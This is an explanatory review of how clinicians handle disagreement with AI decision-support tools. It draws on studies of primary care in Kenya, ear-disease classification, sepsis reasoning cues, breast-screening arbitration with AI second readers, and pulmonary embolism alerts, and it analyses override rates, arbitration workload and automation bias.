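Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that makes its more serious warnings harder to ignore (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). While the clinician fills in the patient's record, a language model checks her entries at several points in the visit. A green signal means it has found no problem. Yellow marks a moderate concern, which she can open or ignore. Red marks a possible danger to the patient, and she has to look at the message before she continues, though she can still reject the advice.

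The study compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who rated visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues estimate that using the tool throughout Penda would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000.

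These results are among the best for any display of disagreement in ordinary care, but there are reasons to be cautious about them. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, took part in the study. Penda also worked hard to get its clinicians to use the tool, so a clinic that merely installed it might see less benefit. The raters relied on the written record, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make their care look better than it is. In the randomised Kenyan trial that Ranji cited, documentation improved but treatment failed just as often.

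The Penda study also compared the whole tool with no tool, so it can't show whether the compulsory red messages caused most of the effect or whether yellow ones would have worked as well.

### What clinicians do with contrary advice

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) measured how often doctors adopt an AI's answer that contradicts their own. Thirteen doctors classified 100 photographs of eardrums as showing chronic middle ear disease, fluid behind the eardrum or neither. Three months later they classified the same photographs again with the AI's answers in view. The AI had classified 95 of the 100 correctly.

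| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer differed from the AI's | 76 of 300 | 187 of 500 | 236 of 500 | 499 of 1,300 |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% | 79.2% |
| Right after accepting | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% | 95.9% |
| Right after rejecting | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% | 31.7% |

Overall, the doctors were right in 64% of their first assessments and 90% of their second. Always accepting the AI's answer would have produced at least 22 more right answers than their second assessments did. The AI was wrong about 5 photographs, and therefore in 65 of the 1,300 assessments. Doctors accepted 16 of those wrong answers, so at most 49 of the 104 answers they rejected were wrong and at least 55 were right. When doctors rejected the AI's answer, they reached the right one only 33 times.

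However, this kind of experiment, called a reader study, can't settle what doctors should do in a clinic. The doctors never saw a message that their answer differed from the AI's. "Acceptance" here means only that the second answer matched the AI's, and doctors sometimes change their minds for other reasons. In 33 assessments, a doctor first agreed with the AI and was right, then gave a wrong answer three months later even though the AI's advice still supported the right one. Some apparent acceptances may also have been unrelated to the AI's advice, and the doctors may have improved during those three months or remembered some photographs.

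The task also differed from clinical practice. Yi and colleagues used only photographs on which two specialists had agreed, which probably removed the hardest cases. They also left out completely normal ears. The doctors spent a median of three seconds on each photograph. In a clinic, a doctor who doubts the AI can clean the ear, look from another angle or test the patient's hearing, any of which might give her better grounds for rejecting its advice.

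The results also depend on how accurate this AI was. Rejecting its answer was usually a mistake because the AI was nearly always right about these photographs. If it were right only 60% of the time, accepting 79% of its contrary answers would be alarming.

### What evidence should come with it?

The doctors in the ear study saw the AI's answer with no reasons and no measure of certainty. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, looked at what other kinds of information do to a clinician's thinking. After observing six intensive care teams on their rounds, they asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud about four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For three of the four patients, each physician could also see information from an AI system, drawn from similar past patients. Different kinds of information had different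 effects:

- Naming an option made physicians think about it. All the displays for one patient mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw one, 12 considered diuretics and 9 of those prescribed them. Only 1 of the 6 physicians without a display considered them.
- Pointing out an unusual feature made them look again. One display flagged a woman's history of heart valve disease, although a recent scan had found none. Four of the five physicians who saw it looked for further signs, concluded that the problem had resolved and felt able to give her more fluid.
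- Showing what earlier clinicians had done led some to doubt their plans. In four cases, physicians moved away from a plan after seeing that very few others had chosen it.
- Recommending a treatment often led to rejection, though a physician who rejected it sometimes found a better reason for her own plan.

These results suggest that a message about a disagreement should start with the fact the clinician may have overlooked. She can check "history of valve disease," but can do little with "the AI recommends less fluid" except accept or reject it. But Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether any of the information improved decisions, and treatment for sepsis often has no known right answer. The same effects could also do harm, because physicians might consider a bad option as readily as a good one once it is named, and earlier clinicians may all have made the same mistake. Some participants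 wanted to see the unusual features only after forming their own impression, which favors showing them late.

An AI system can also show the clinician where its own parts disagree. Koh, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORAL*, built a system in which four AI agents separately judge a patient's likely depression, anxiety, stress and sleep from data such as phone use and physical activity. A fifth agent combines their judgements, the four can object to how it represents them, and their objections stay visible to the clinician. Twenty-two psychiatrists and psychiatry residents in South Korea reviewed prepared cases with this system and with a simpler one in which a single agent did everything. They rated each system from 1 to 7.

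| The system helped me to ... | Single agent | CHORAL |
|---|---|---|
| see alternative interpretations | 4.25 | 5.41 |
| find grounds to challenge its judgement | 4.45 | 5.07 |
| tell what to trust from what to verify | 4.61 | 5.11 |
| decide which concerns come first | 4.95 | 5.02 |

The first three differences are statistically significant and the last is not. One participant said that a visible objection gave them "something concrete to challenge". Several said they wouldn't have time to read the agents' discussion during a consultation and would rather review it beforehand, with the disagreements and unresolved questions highlighted.

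Ratings can't show whether clinicians challenged the system more often when it was wrong. The extra discussion also didn't make the system an accurate forecaster. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.673, compared with 0.672 for assuming that every patient would stay the same. The system predicted 118 of 295 deteriorations, while that assumption can't predict any, but it gave about 2.5 false alerts for each correct one.

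Agreement among the agents may also reassure clinicians more than it should. One participant felt more comfortable just knowing that the answer had been "checked from several angles", but all the agents run on the same model and may share its mistakes. Their agreement is therefore not equivalent to a second opinion, though an objection can still help by directing the clinician to the evidence.

Clinicians on a busy ward may want much less than this. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about software that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. When shown two explanations of the same prediction that gave different reasons, or ranked the reasons differently, most did not mind as long as the prediction was right, because they would examine the patient anyway.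 Half wanted explanations to be short and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or how it might be biased. Ten preferred information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate, to routine facts such as length of stay.

Every prediction in those interviews was correct, so the participants never had to recognize a false alarm that came with a persuasive explanation. That situation is more dangerous, and explanations did little to protect clinicians from the biased model in Jabbour's experiment. Clinicians still have to check for themselves, though an explanation can help them decide where to look.

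For an urgent disagreement, these studies suggest a message of two or three lines. It might give the AI's answer, how often such answers have been right at this hospital, and the finding that most supports it. Further detail could be one click away. A message about the wrist X-ray, for example, could mark the suspected crack and state that 6 in 10 such marks are fractures. Nobody has shown that this format works better than the others, but it would be easy to test.

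### What should the record of an override hold?

A hospital can find out whether its messages help only if it records what happened after each one. Oke (2026), in *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines*, proposes linking each clinician's response to the data the AI used, the software version, the AI's output and what the clinician's screen displayed. The hospital could then check whether a doctor overrode a warning or the warning never appeared, and whether a wrong answer came from an old software version or a missing blood test. The proposal is untested, and Oke acknowledges that the records would create more sensitive data.

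To judge who was right, the hospital also needs to record any answer the clinician gave before seeing the AI's, and what the patient turned out to have.

Oke also insists that a missing response must not count as acceptance. Suppose clinicians accept 40 of 100 flags, override 10 and never respond to the other 50. If the software counts silence as acceptance, the hospital will report that clinicians accepted 90% of the flags, though they recorded accepting only 40%. The report would also hide the 50 unanswered flags, which may be the hospital's best evidence of alert fatigue.

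The clinician's reason is useful too, because it may reveal a fault in the software or a fact the software didn't have. But if clinicians had to explain every override, they would soon paste in a stock sentence, as they would for notes. Choosing from a short, optional list of reasons, such as "already treated", "poor image", "another test rules it out" and "patient declined", would take a second or two. Fewer clinicians would answer, but those who did would be more likely to give their real reason. Since they would not be typical of everyone who overrides the AI, the hospital could use their answers to find problems but not to estimate how common each problem is.

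Requiring clinicians to give a reason can still be useful. Cenacchi and colleagues cite a system that reduced inappropriate prescribing by making clinicians briefly justify exceptions. This requirement is easiest to defend when the messages are rare and usually right, and a mistake could be serious, as when a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy.

Even a complete count of overrides doesn't show how many mistakes clinicians made. Suppose two hospitals each use the same AI for 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and at each hospital it is wrong in 100 of them. Clinicians at both hospitals override it 100 times, so both report an override rate of 10%. At the first hospital, they override exactly the 100 wrong answers, and no errors remain. At the second, they override at random, so they correct about 10 errors and introduce about 90, which leaves about 180.

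The ear study shows something similar with real doctors. Senior and junior residents overrode the AI's contrary answers at fairly similar rates, 16% and 20%, but the seniors were right in 14 of 30 overrides and the juniors in 8 of 48. A department that tried to reduce overrides equally in both groups would discourage many more correct overrides among the seniors. It would do better to follow up a random sample of overrides and a sample of acceptances, since a count of overrides misses the mistakes that doctors accept.

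Before showing clinicians any disagreements, the hospital can run the software silently for a few months, find out what the patients had, and count how often the AI was right when the clinician disagreed. If the AI was right in only 4 of 200 disagreements, interrupting clinicians would probably do more harm than good, unless those 4 patients had something as serious as a collapsed lung.

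## What happens when a third reader settles the disagreement?

When an AI's disagreement appears only as a message on a screen, the clinician has to settle it herself. Breast screening programmes that use double reading can send the case to an arbitrator, as they already do when two human readers disagree. If an AI replaces one of those readers, the arbitrators get more cases, and in many of them the only sign of a possible abnormality is a box that the software has drawn on an image.

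### Arbitration in British breast screening

The British programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, describe how it then decides whom to recall:

1. A first reader, such as a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, looks at the images and decides whether to recall the woman. The reader can mark a suspicious area on a paper diagram.
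2. A second reader does the same.
3. If both clear the woman, she waits for her next invitation. If only one wants to recall her, the case goes to arbitration. If both do, some centres recall her directly, while others send these cases to arbitration too.
4. The arbitrators look at the new images, any images from her previous screen and both readers' notes, and make the final decision.

The second reader is often not independent. At four of the five British services studied in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), the second reader could see the first reader's decision before making her own. An AI that receives only the images can't be influenced by that decision, so it is likely to disagree with the first reader more often than a human second reader would. It also gives the arbitrators less information,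 because it marks areas on the image without giving a reason. A second human still has to read any images that the software can't process, such as those of women with breast implants.

A programme can use the AI at four points in this process. The choice affects how many cases need arbitration and what has to happen for the programme to find a cancer that the first reader missed.

| Role of the AI | What happens when opinions differ | A cancer the first reader missed is found if |
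|---|---|---|
| Independent second reader | Arbitrators decide | the AI flags it and the arbitrators agree |
| Second reader only when it agrees with the first | A second human reads the images, and arbitrators decide if the two humans differ | the AI and the second human both flag it and the arbitrators agree |
| Extra reader after two humans | Arbitrators review women whom the humans cleared and the AI flagged | the second human or the AI flags it and the arbitrators agree |
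| Arbitrator between two humans | The AI decides | the second human flags it and the AI agrees |

### The AI as second reader

Warren's team tested the first of these designs on the records of 50,000 women from two London centres, most of them screened in 2016. The researchers knew which women turned out to have cancer within 39 months. They excluded images the AI couldn't process and a few unclear records, leaving 45,602 women.

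The researchers compared the original pair of human readers with a pair consisting of the original first reader and an AI developed by Google, where several of the researchers work. When either pair's decisions required arbitration under the centre's rules, two present-day readers arbitrated the case afresh. In all, 22 readers settled 8,732 cases. Earlier studies had mostly simulated arbitration.

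| | Two humans | One human and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to arbitration | 3,449 | 5,283 |
| Women recalled | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Sensitivity | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Sensitivity looks low because it is measured against every cancer that appeared within 39 months, including interval cancers and those found at the next screen. Some of these were probably too small for anyone to see at the time. The researchers decided beforehand to accept the AI if sensitivity and specificity each fell by less than 5 percentage points, and it passed easily. Sensitivity with the AI could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better.

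This similar final result hides a large difference before arbitration. The percentages in the paper correspond to the following numbers of cancers:

| When the cancer was found | Total | Two humans: flagged | Two humans: recalled after arbitration | Human and AI: flagged | Human and AI: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screens | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
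| At the next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, a human reader and the AI together had flagged 70 more cancers than two human readers. After arbitration, the difference was only 9, which could be due to chance. The AI could have led to earlier diagnosis of dozens of cancers, but the arbitrators cleared most of the women who had them.

The arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly flagged a woman with cancer. Of these cancers, 28 appeared between screens and 52 at the next screen, together 86%. But the arbitrators also prevented unnecessary recalls for 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women the AI had wrongly flagged, about 25 for every cancer they dismissed.

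Whether that was a good exchange depends on how a programme weighs missed cancers against needless recalls. With the weights used earlier for sorting cases, where a missed disease counts 100 and a needless recall 1, the 93 cancers total 9,300 and the needless recalls 2,307. But those weights overstate the harm here, because a recall would not have led to a diagnosis in every case, and a cancer found at the next screen is diagnosed late rather than missed. Recalling everyone the AI flagged would also have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%, which few screening clinics could handle.

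Arbitrators' decisions also vary. At one of the two centres, every recall went to arbitration, including those of the 183 women whose cancers the programme had originally found. The new arbitrators cleared 18 of these women, all of whom the original arbitrators had recalled. The new arbitrators knew their decisions affected nobody, which may have made them less careful. Even so, the result suggests a different pair of arbitrators might have decided some of the 93 cases differently.

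### Why did they reject correct flags?

One explanation is that the arbitrators missed the same things as the first reader. The original screening had let through the cancers that appeared later, so to accept the AI's flag, the arbitrators had to see something that two colleagues with similar training had missed or dismissed.

The arbitrators seem to have been poor at recognising cancers that only the AI had flagged. The AI flagged about 105 of the 371 women whose cancers appeared later, and about 25 of those 105 (24%) were recalled. Of the 3,124 healthy women whom the AI flagged, 817 (26%) were recalled. So among these women, the arbitrators were no more likely to recall one who had cancer than one who didn't. (The comparison is rough, because the 105 comes from rounded percentages and one centre recalled women without arbitration if both readers agreed.) By contrast, arbitration upheld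 93% of the AI's flags for cancers that the original screening had found.

However, not all of the AI's correct flags should have persuaded the arbitrators. Specialists had recorded where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of these, the AI had marked only places without cancer, so the arbitrators had good reason to reject the marks, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere in the same breast or in the other one. In the other 48 cases, the AI had correctly marked at least one cancer. In 24 of those, it had made no other marks that could have distracted the arbitrators, and they still cleared the woman.

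The arbitrators' decisions may also have depended on what they saw and in what order. They first looked at the new images and any from the previous screen, and then saw the first reader's notes and the AI's boxes at the same time. By that point, they may already have decided that the images were normal. The boxes came without a score, so a mark that barely passed the AI's threshold looked the same as one far above it. The software also didn't label each finding as a lump or a calcification (a speck of calcium, which is usually harmless).

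The arbitrators also knew that the AI had not compared the new images with earlier ones. Three-quarters of the 93 women had images from a previous screen, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with the AI as second reader. Radiologists rely on earlier images because a spot that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless. But some cancers grow slowly, and the arbitrators may have cleared some of these women because they saw no change.

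False marks probably reduced the arbitrators' trust as well. The overruled cases averaged 1.27 wrongly placed boxes, compared with 0.52 among all the women with cancer. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 arbitrators said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Only one of the 22 had used AI before the study, and they prepared with a ten-minute video, 100 example cases and a short pilot. More experienced users might do better, but they might also accept the AI's flags too readily.

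### How much time does arbitration use up?

Arbitration takes longer than a single read, so the extra arbitrations offset part of the time the AI saves. Kelly's team estimated the change in workload for five British screening services, using the records of 125,000 women. With the AI as second reader, ordinary human reads fell from 249,916 to 133,943, while arbitrations rose from 7,740 to 12,408.

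Suppose one arbitration takes as much staff time as w ordinary reads. The total work is then

two humans: 249,916 + 7,740w

one human and the AI: 133,943 + 12,408w.

Kelly and colleagues set w at 5, based on an older British study in which an arbitration took 132 seconds and a single read took 25. At that value, the total reading time is equivalent to 288,616 single reads without the AI and 195,983 with it, a saving of 32%. The two totals are equal when 4,668w = 115,973, or when w is about 25, so the saving would disappear only if each arbitration took more than ten minutes of staff time.

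A w of five may be too low. If the 132 seconds is elapsed time and two people arbitrate together, w is closer to 10 and the saving falls to 21%. With three people it falls to about 13%. Some services also let radiographers do ordinary reads but not arbitrations, so the extra work goes to staff who are harder to find. A service that is short of senior radiologists could save reading time overall and still have a longer queue for arbitration.

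The increase in arbitration also depends on local rules. In Warren's study, arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the one that arbitrated every recall. The second centre already arbitrated so many cases that the AI's extra flags made less difference. The paper reports time savings of 36% and 44%, but if one arbitration counts as five reads, its figures for reads and arbitrations give about 33% and 34%.

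A badly set threshold can increase the work much more. Kelly's team ran the AI silently at two London services in late 2023 and early 2024, with a threshold based on images from about 2016. At one service, the AI flagged 11.3% of women, while the first readers flagged 3.8%. So at least 7.5% would have needed arbitration because only the AI had flagged them, almost twice the proportion sent to arbitration for any reason in the older records. The researchers then raised the threshold, and the AI's rate fell to 6.7%. They attribute the problem partly to newer mammography machines.

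Kelly and colleagues also report that adding the AI raised cancer detection by about 18%, from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women. But they only modelled which cancers would reach arbitration or the clinic, and nobody arbitrated the cases. When Warren's readers arbitrated cases at two of the same services, detection was 7.8 per 1,000 with the AI and 7.6 without it. A simulation that assumes arbitrators will recognise every cancer they see can therefore greatly overstate the benefit.

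### Asking a second human first

One way to reduce arbitration is to use the AI as second reader only when it agrees with the first. *Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening* (2023) simulated this on 280,594 past cases from seven sites in two countries. The AI agreed with the first reader in 245,395 cases (87%), which needed no second human reader. A second human read the other 35,199 and disagreed with the first in 5,056, so 2% of all cases went to arbitration, compared with 13% if the AI had been an independent second reader.

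If an arbitration again counts as five reads, the independent AI would require human work equal to about 457,000 reads. The agreement-only design would require about 341,000, a quarter less, because one extra read, rather than a panel, settles most disagreements with the AI.

However, this design gives the AI much less influence. In about 30,000 of the 35,199 disagreements, the second human sided with the first and the AI's opinion had no further effect. If only the AI flagged a cancer, the arbitrators saw the case only if the second human flagged it too. The design can save time and keep detection at about the level of double reading, but it can't find cancers that both humans miss.

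The simulation also reused decisions that the second reader had made during ordinary work. In practice, a second reader who received only disputed cases would know that the AI and a colleague had disagreed, which might change how she judged the cases.

De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) simulated the same idea more recently in Aberdeen. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, they ran an AI called Mia alongside ordinary double reading for 10,889 women. If Mia had replaced the second reader only when it and the first reader both cleared the woman, human reading would have fallen by 37% and the recall rate by 12%, and every cancer that double reading found would still have been detected.

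### The AI as an extra reader

A programme whose main aim is to find more cancers can keep both human readers and add the AI after them. Arbitrators then review the women whom the humans cleared but the AI flagged. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes the first large test of this approach in ordinary practice, at four Hungarian sites between 2021 and early 2023. The extra review found 24 more cancers and led to 70 more recalls. Many of the researchers worked for Kheiron, which made the software.

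Two studies published in 2026 used the same design. One, the Aberdeen study, used a version of the same software. The other, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), used Transpara, the software in the MASAI trial, at a German screening unit.

| | Women | Extra cases reviewed | Extra recalls | Extra cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 25,065 | 2,210 | 70 | 24 |
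| Aberdeen | 10,889 | 1,345 | 55 | 11 |
| Germany | 15,356 | 861 | 149 | 10 |

All three needed roughly 90 to 120 extra reviews to find one more cancer. Recalls per extra cancer varied more, at about 3 in Hungary, 5 in Aberdeen and 15 in Germany. The German panel was evidently more willing to recall women whom only the AI had flagged, but this alone doesn't show that it found more of the cancers it could have found. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, also found that AI raised recall in some programmes and lowered it in others. It attributes this to where programmes set the threshold and how they settle disagreements, rather than to the algorithm.

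In Aberdeen, 4 of the 11 extra cancers were in women whom one human reader had flagged and arbitrators had then cleared. A second review with the AI's mark led to their diagnoses. So arbitrators can change their minds when the AI flags a case that they or their colleagues have dismissed.

Usually, though, the arbitrators rejected the AI's flag. Those in Aberdeen cleared 1,290 of the 1,345 women, in 54% of cases because earlier images showed no notable change and in 30% because the marked area looked harmless. We don't yet know how many of these women had cancer, because de Vries and colleagues lack three years of follow-up. The three studies show what the extra reviews found but not what the arbitrators rejected by mistake, so none of them can give a figure comparable to Warren's 93.

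Almost two-thirds of the reviews in Aberdeen took 30 seconds or less, and about 90% took no more than a minute, which de Vries and colleagues say is about as long as an ordinary read. This suggests that arbitrating a flag from the AI may take less time than the five reads Kelly assumed, though two or three people reviewed each case. The short times may also mean that arbitrators rejected many flags after a brief look. They recalled 0.8% of the women they reviewed within 30 seconds and 17% of those they reviewed for one to two minutes. Suspicious cases take longer to review, so this doesn't show that slower reviews would have found more cancers. Three of the 11 cancers were in the group reviewed within 30 seconds.

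In the German results, the AI found 13 of the 14 invasive lobular cancers, which often spread through the breast without forming a clear lump, while the average radiologist found 7. But all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a slow-growing, hormone-sensitive type. The AI also missed 13 cancers that humans found, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. Lehnen and colleagues estimate that if the AI had replaced one of the two readers instead of joining them, the unit would have detected the 10 cancers that only the AI found but missed four or five that the two readers caught.

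The extra work is fairly small, at about 4% to 6% of all reading in Hungary and 6% in Aberdeen. When Ng and colleagues simulated a stricter threshold on the final stage of the Hungarian rollout, the number of extra reviews fell from 1,186 to 457, and the programme would still have found 10 of the 11 extra cancers.

A programme can also use the time saved by one design to do the extra reading that another requires. In De Vries and colleagues' main proposal, Mia replaces the second reader when Mia and the first reader both clear a woman, and women flagged only by Mia get an extra review. In their model, this found 10% more cancers than double reading and recalled about the same number of women. It cut human reading by 31% with one arbitrator, 25% with two and 19% with three. The extra reviews took place, but the savings in second reads were simulated.

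### The AI as arbitrator

The AI could instead settle disagreements between two human readers. In Warren's study of 50,000 women, the AI was the second reader and humans did all the arbitration, so the results don't directly measure how well an AI would arbitrate. Some coverage in March 2026 gave the impression that they did. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* (2026), for example, misread the study and reported that AI had "performed comparably to human arbitrators".

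At least one of the two human readers flagged 403 of the 723 cancers, and human arbitrators kept 347 of these. Even a perfect AI arbitrator could therefore find only 56 more, because it would never receive the 320 that neither reader flagged. An AI second reader can flag some of those.

Using AI as the arbiter would also save less time than using it as the second reader. In Warren's study, arbitration made up about 16% of the work of double reading, again counting each arbitration as five reads. An AI that did all the arbitration would save about half as much work as the AI saved as second reader.

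The cases would also be difficult. Google's AI doesn't use images from earlier screens, which were the most common reason the Aberdeen arbitrators cleared women. An AI without these images would have to settle disagreements with less information than the readers had. A programme could test an AI arbitrator cheaply by running it on past disagreements and comparing its decisions with whether the women turned out to have cancer. The test would need long follow-up, because a woman the original arbitrators cleared may have had a cancer that nobody found for years.

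### Can arbitrators make better use of the AI?

If arbitrators distrust the AI, hiding which opinion came from it might help. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a similar approach in Strasbourg. Four radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, with a first reader's marks on the images. The researchers randomly varied whether the marks came from an AI or a radiologist and whether they told the reviewer the source. The AI's marks looked the same as a radiologist's.

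Reviewers did worse when the source was hidden, correcting a first reader's mistake in 13.6% of cases, compared with 19.1% when they knew who had made the marks. They also dismissed 13 correct flags, all from the AI, and had known the source in 7 of these cases. Because the split was nearly even, the main problem was probably what the AI had flagged, such as a small or faint tumour, though the numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect of knowing that the AI had made the flag.

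This was a single review rather than formal arbitration, and the reviewers had no earlier images. Sossavi and colleagues also cite ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which consensus panels gave the AI's flags less weight than radiologists' flags. That may be partly sensible, because the two kinds of flag can differ in how often they are right. Arbitrators also need to know whether a flag came from the AI or a radiologist to interpret it properly, since only the radiologist will have compared the images with earlier ones.

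Warren's arbitrators could see where the AI had found something, which is clearly better than being told only that it flagged the woman. Yet in 24 cases they cleared the woman even though the AI had marked only one box and it was correct. Warren and colleagues suggest showing how confident the AI is about each box and what kind of abnormality it has marked, reducing the number of false boxes, and building AI that compares new images with old ones. The last seems the most promising, because the arbitrators' most common reason for rejecting a flag was "no change". That would be a weaker reason to clear a woman if the AI had taken her earlier images into account and still flagged her.

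Feedback could help arbitrators learn which flags to trust. An arbitrator who wrongly clears a woman may not find out for up to three years, if at all. A service could send its arbitrators the outcomes of the flags they rejected, but it would have to include the correct rejections. On average, each of Warren's 22 readers took part in about 8 of the 93 mistaken rejections and 210 of the 2,307 correct ones. Readers who heard about only their 8 mistakes might start accepting almost every flag.

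A quicker method would be for arbitrators to practise on past cases. A service could mix overruled cancers with overruled false alarms, ask arbitrators to tell them apart and show them the answer each time. If they improved, this would show that the cancers were visible and that training could help. If they did no better than chance, more training would be pointless, because the AI would be responding to something people can't see or flagging some of these women by luck.

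Of the 2,400 women whose AI flags Warren's arbitrators overruled, 93 (about 1 in 26) had cancer within 39 months, compared with about 1 in 150 of the other women the process cleared. The AI's flag therefore still indicated a higher risk of cancer after the arbitrators had rejected it, but the programme made no use of that information. A programme could consider options for these women other than an immediate recall or a three-year wait.

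One option is to invite these women for another mammogram after a year. By then, a growing cancer might be visible, and the arbitrators would have a new image to compare with the old one. Suppose this found a third of the 93 cancers. The 2,400 extra mammograms would then find 31 cancers, or about 13 per 1,000, compared with 7.8 per 1,000 at the original screen. But the one-third is a guess, and some of the cancers would cause symptoms before the year was up. More than 2,300 healthy women would also have an extra mammogram and perhaps a year of worry. An MRI scan, which Dembrower's simulated rule reserved for women with very high scores, would give an answer sooner but cost more.

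Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up and extra imaging as possibilities but tested neither. A trial could randomly assign women whose positive reading was overruled to a mammogram after one year or after the usual three, and compare how many large or advanced cancers each group later had.

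## Who decides when there is no third reader?

Outside screening, a clinician who disagrees with an AI usually settles the disagreement herself, often within minutes and without telling anyone. A hospital can accept this, or it can involve a colleague, order another test or consult the patient.

### What radiologists did about lung clots

The largest record of such decisions comes from an American hospital system. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs that can be fatal. The hospitals took 62,915 of these scans after introducing an AI system. When the AI detected a clot, it displayed an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious spot, usually after the radiologist had opened the scan. The radiologist then made the final diagnosis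 and signed the report.

In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, radiologists diagnosed one in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's all-clears more readily than its alarms. The percentages exaggerate the difference, because the AI cleared about nine scans in ten. For every 1,000 scans, radiologists rejected about 17 alarms and diagnosed about 16 clots that the AI had not flagged, so they disagreed with its alarms about as often as with its all-clears.

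The time of day made little difference to how often radiologists rejected alarms. In a subset of 53,880 scans, they rejected 18.5% during the day and 15.4% at night, a gap that could be due to chance. Individual radiologists varied far more. Some rejected half of the alarms and others almost none. Part of this variation is chance, because each radiologist sees few alarms. The median radiologist read about five of these scans a month, which would produce roughly seven alarms a year. At that rate, someone who rejects 15% of alarms in the long run would reject none in about one year out of three.

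The researchers also looked at the 1,375 patients, out of 35,896, who had another scan within 30 days. The percentages they report correspond to 74 patients whose first scan had led to a disagreement.

| First scan | Patients | Both later saw a clot | Both later saw none | Only the radiologist later saw one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist saw a clot | 48 | 7 | 26 | 15 |
| Only the AI detected a clot | 26 | 8 | 17 | 1 |

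Doctors normally treat a diagnosed clot with blood thinners, and it may have gone by the second scan, so the first row doesn't establish that radiologists were usually wrong when they diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of repeat scans. The 8 patients in the second row are more worrying, because a radiologist had rejected the AI's alarm and the second scan led both radiologist and AI to find a clot, though some of these clots may have been new. Doctors also choose whom to rescan, so these 74 patients can't show who was usually right.

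### Learning or automation bias?

The fall in rejections could be good or bad. Suppose the AI raises 1,000 alarms a year, of which 800 are correct and 200 are false. Radiologists reject 300 in the first year and 120 in the second.

| | Correct alarms rejected | False alarms accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Second year, if they learned which alarms to trust | 10 | 90 | 100 |
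| Second year, if they simply deferred more often | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Learning halves the mistakes, while automation bias only replaces missed clots with false diagnoses. The rejection rate and the number of clots diagnosed are the same in both cases. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add a third possible explanation, that hospitals may encourage agreement because a rejected alarm looks bad if the patient turns out to have a clot.

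The researchers also recorded how often each radiologist hovered over the AI's picture of the suspected clot. Radiologists who hovered for about a quarter of the alarms agreed with the AI most often, 91% of the time. Those who hovered for 8% of alarms and those who hovered for 45% both agreed about 81% of the time. The researchers suggest that the 8% group was ignoring the AI and the 45% group was checking it closely. If so, two radiologists who reject the AI's alarms equally often could need opposite advice.

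Patient mortality stayed roughly the same after the AI was introduced, which is some evidence against a large harm. To find out whether radiologists had learned, the hospitals could ask specialists to reread the scans from a random sample of each year's alarms, without telling them what the AI or the first radiologist had concluded.

### What cardiologists say they would do

Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, used data from PROTEUS, a trial of AI for stress echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans that show how the heart responds to exercise or to a drug that makes it work harder. The AI rated each patient's risk of severe narrowing of the heart's arteries as high or low. Among 854 patients, the AI's rating matched the cardiologist's conclusion in 512 cases (60%) and differed in 113 (13%). The AI rejected 222 scans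 (26%) because of poor image quality, and in the remaining 7 cases the cardiologist reached no conclusion.

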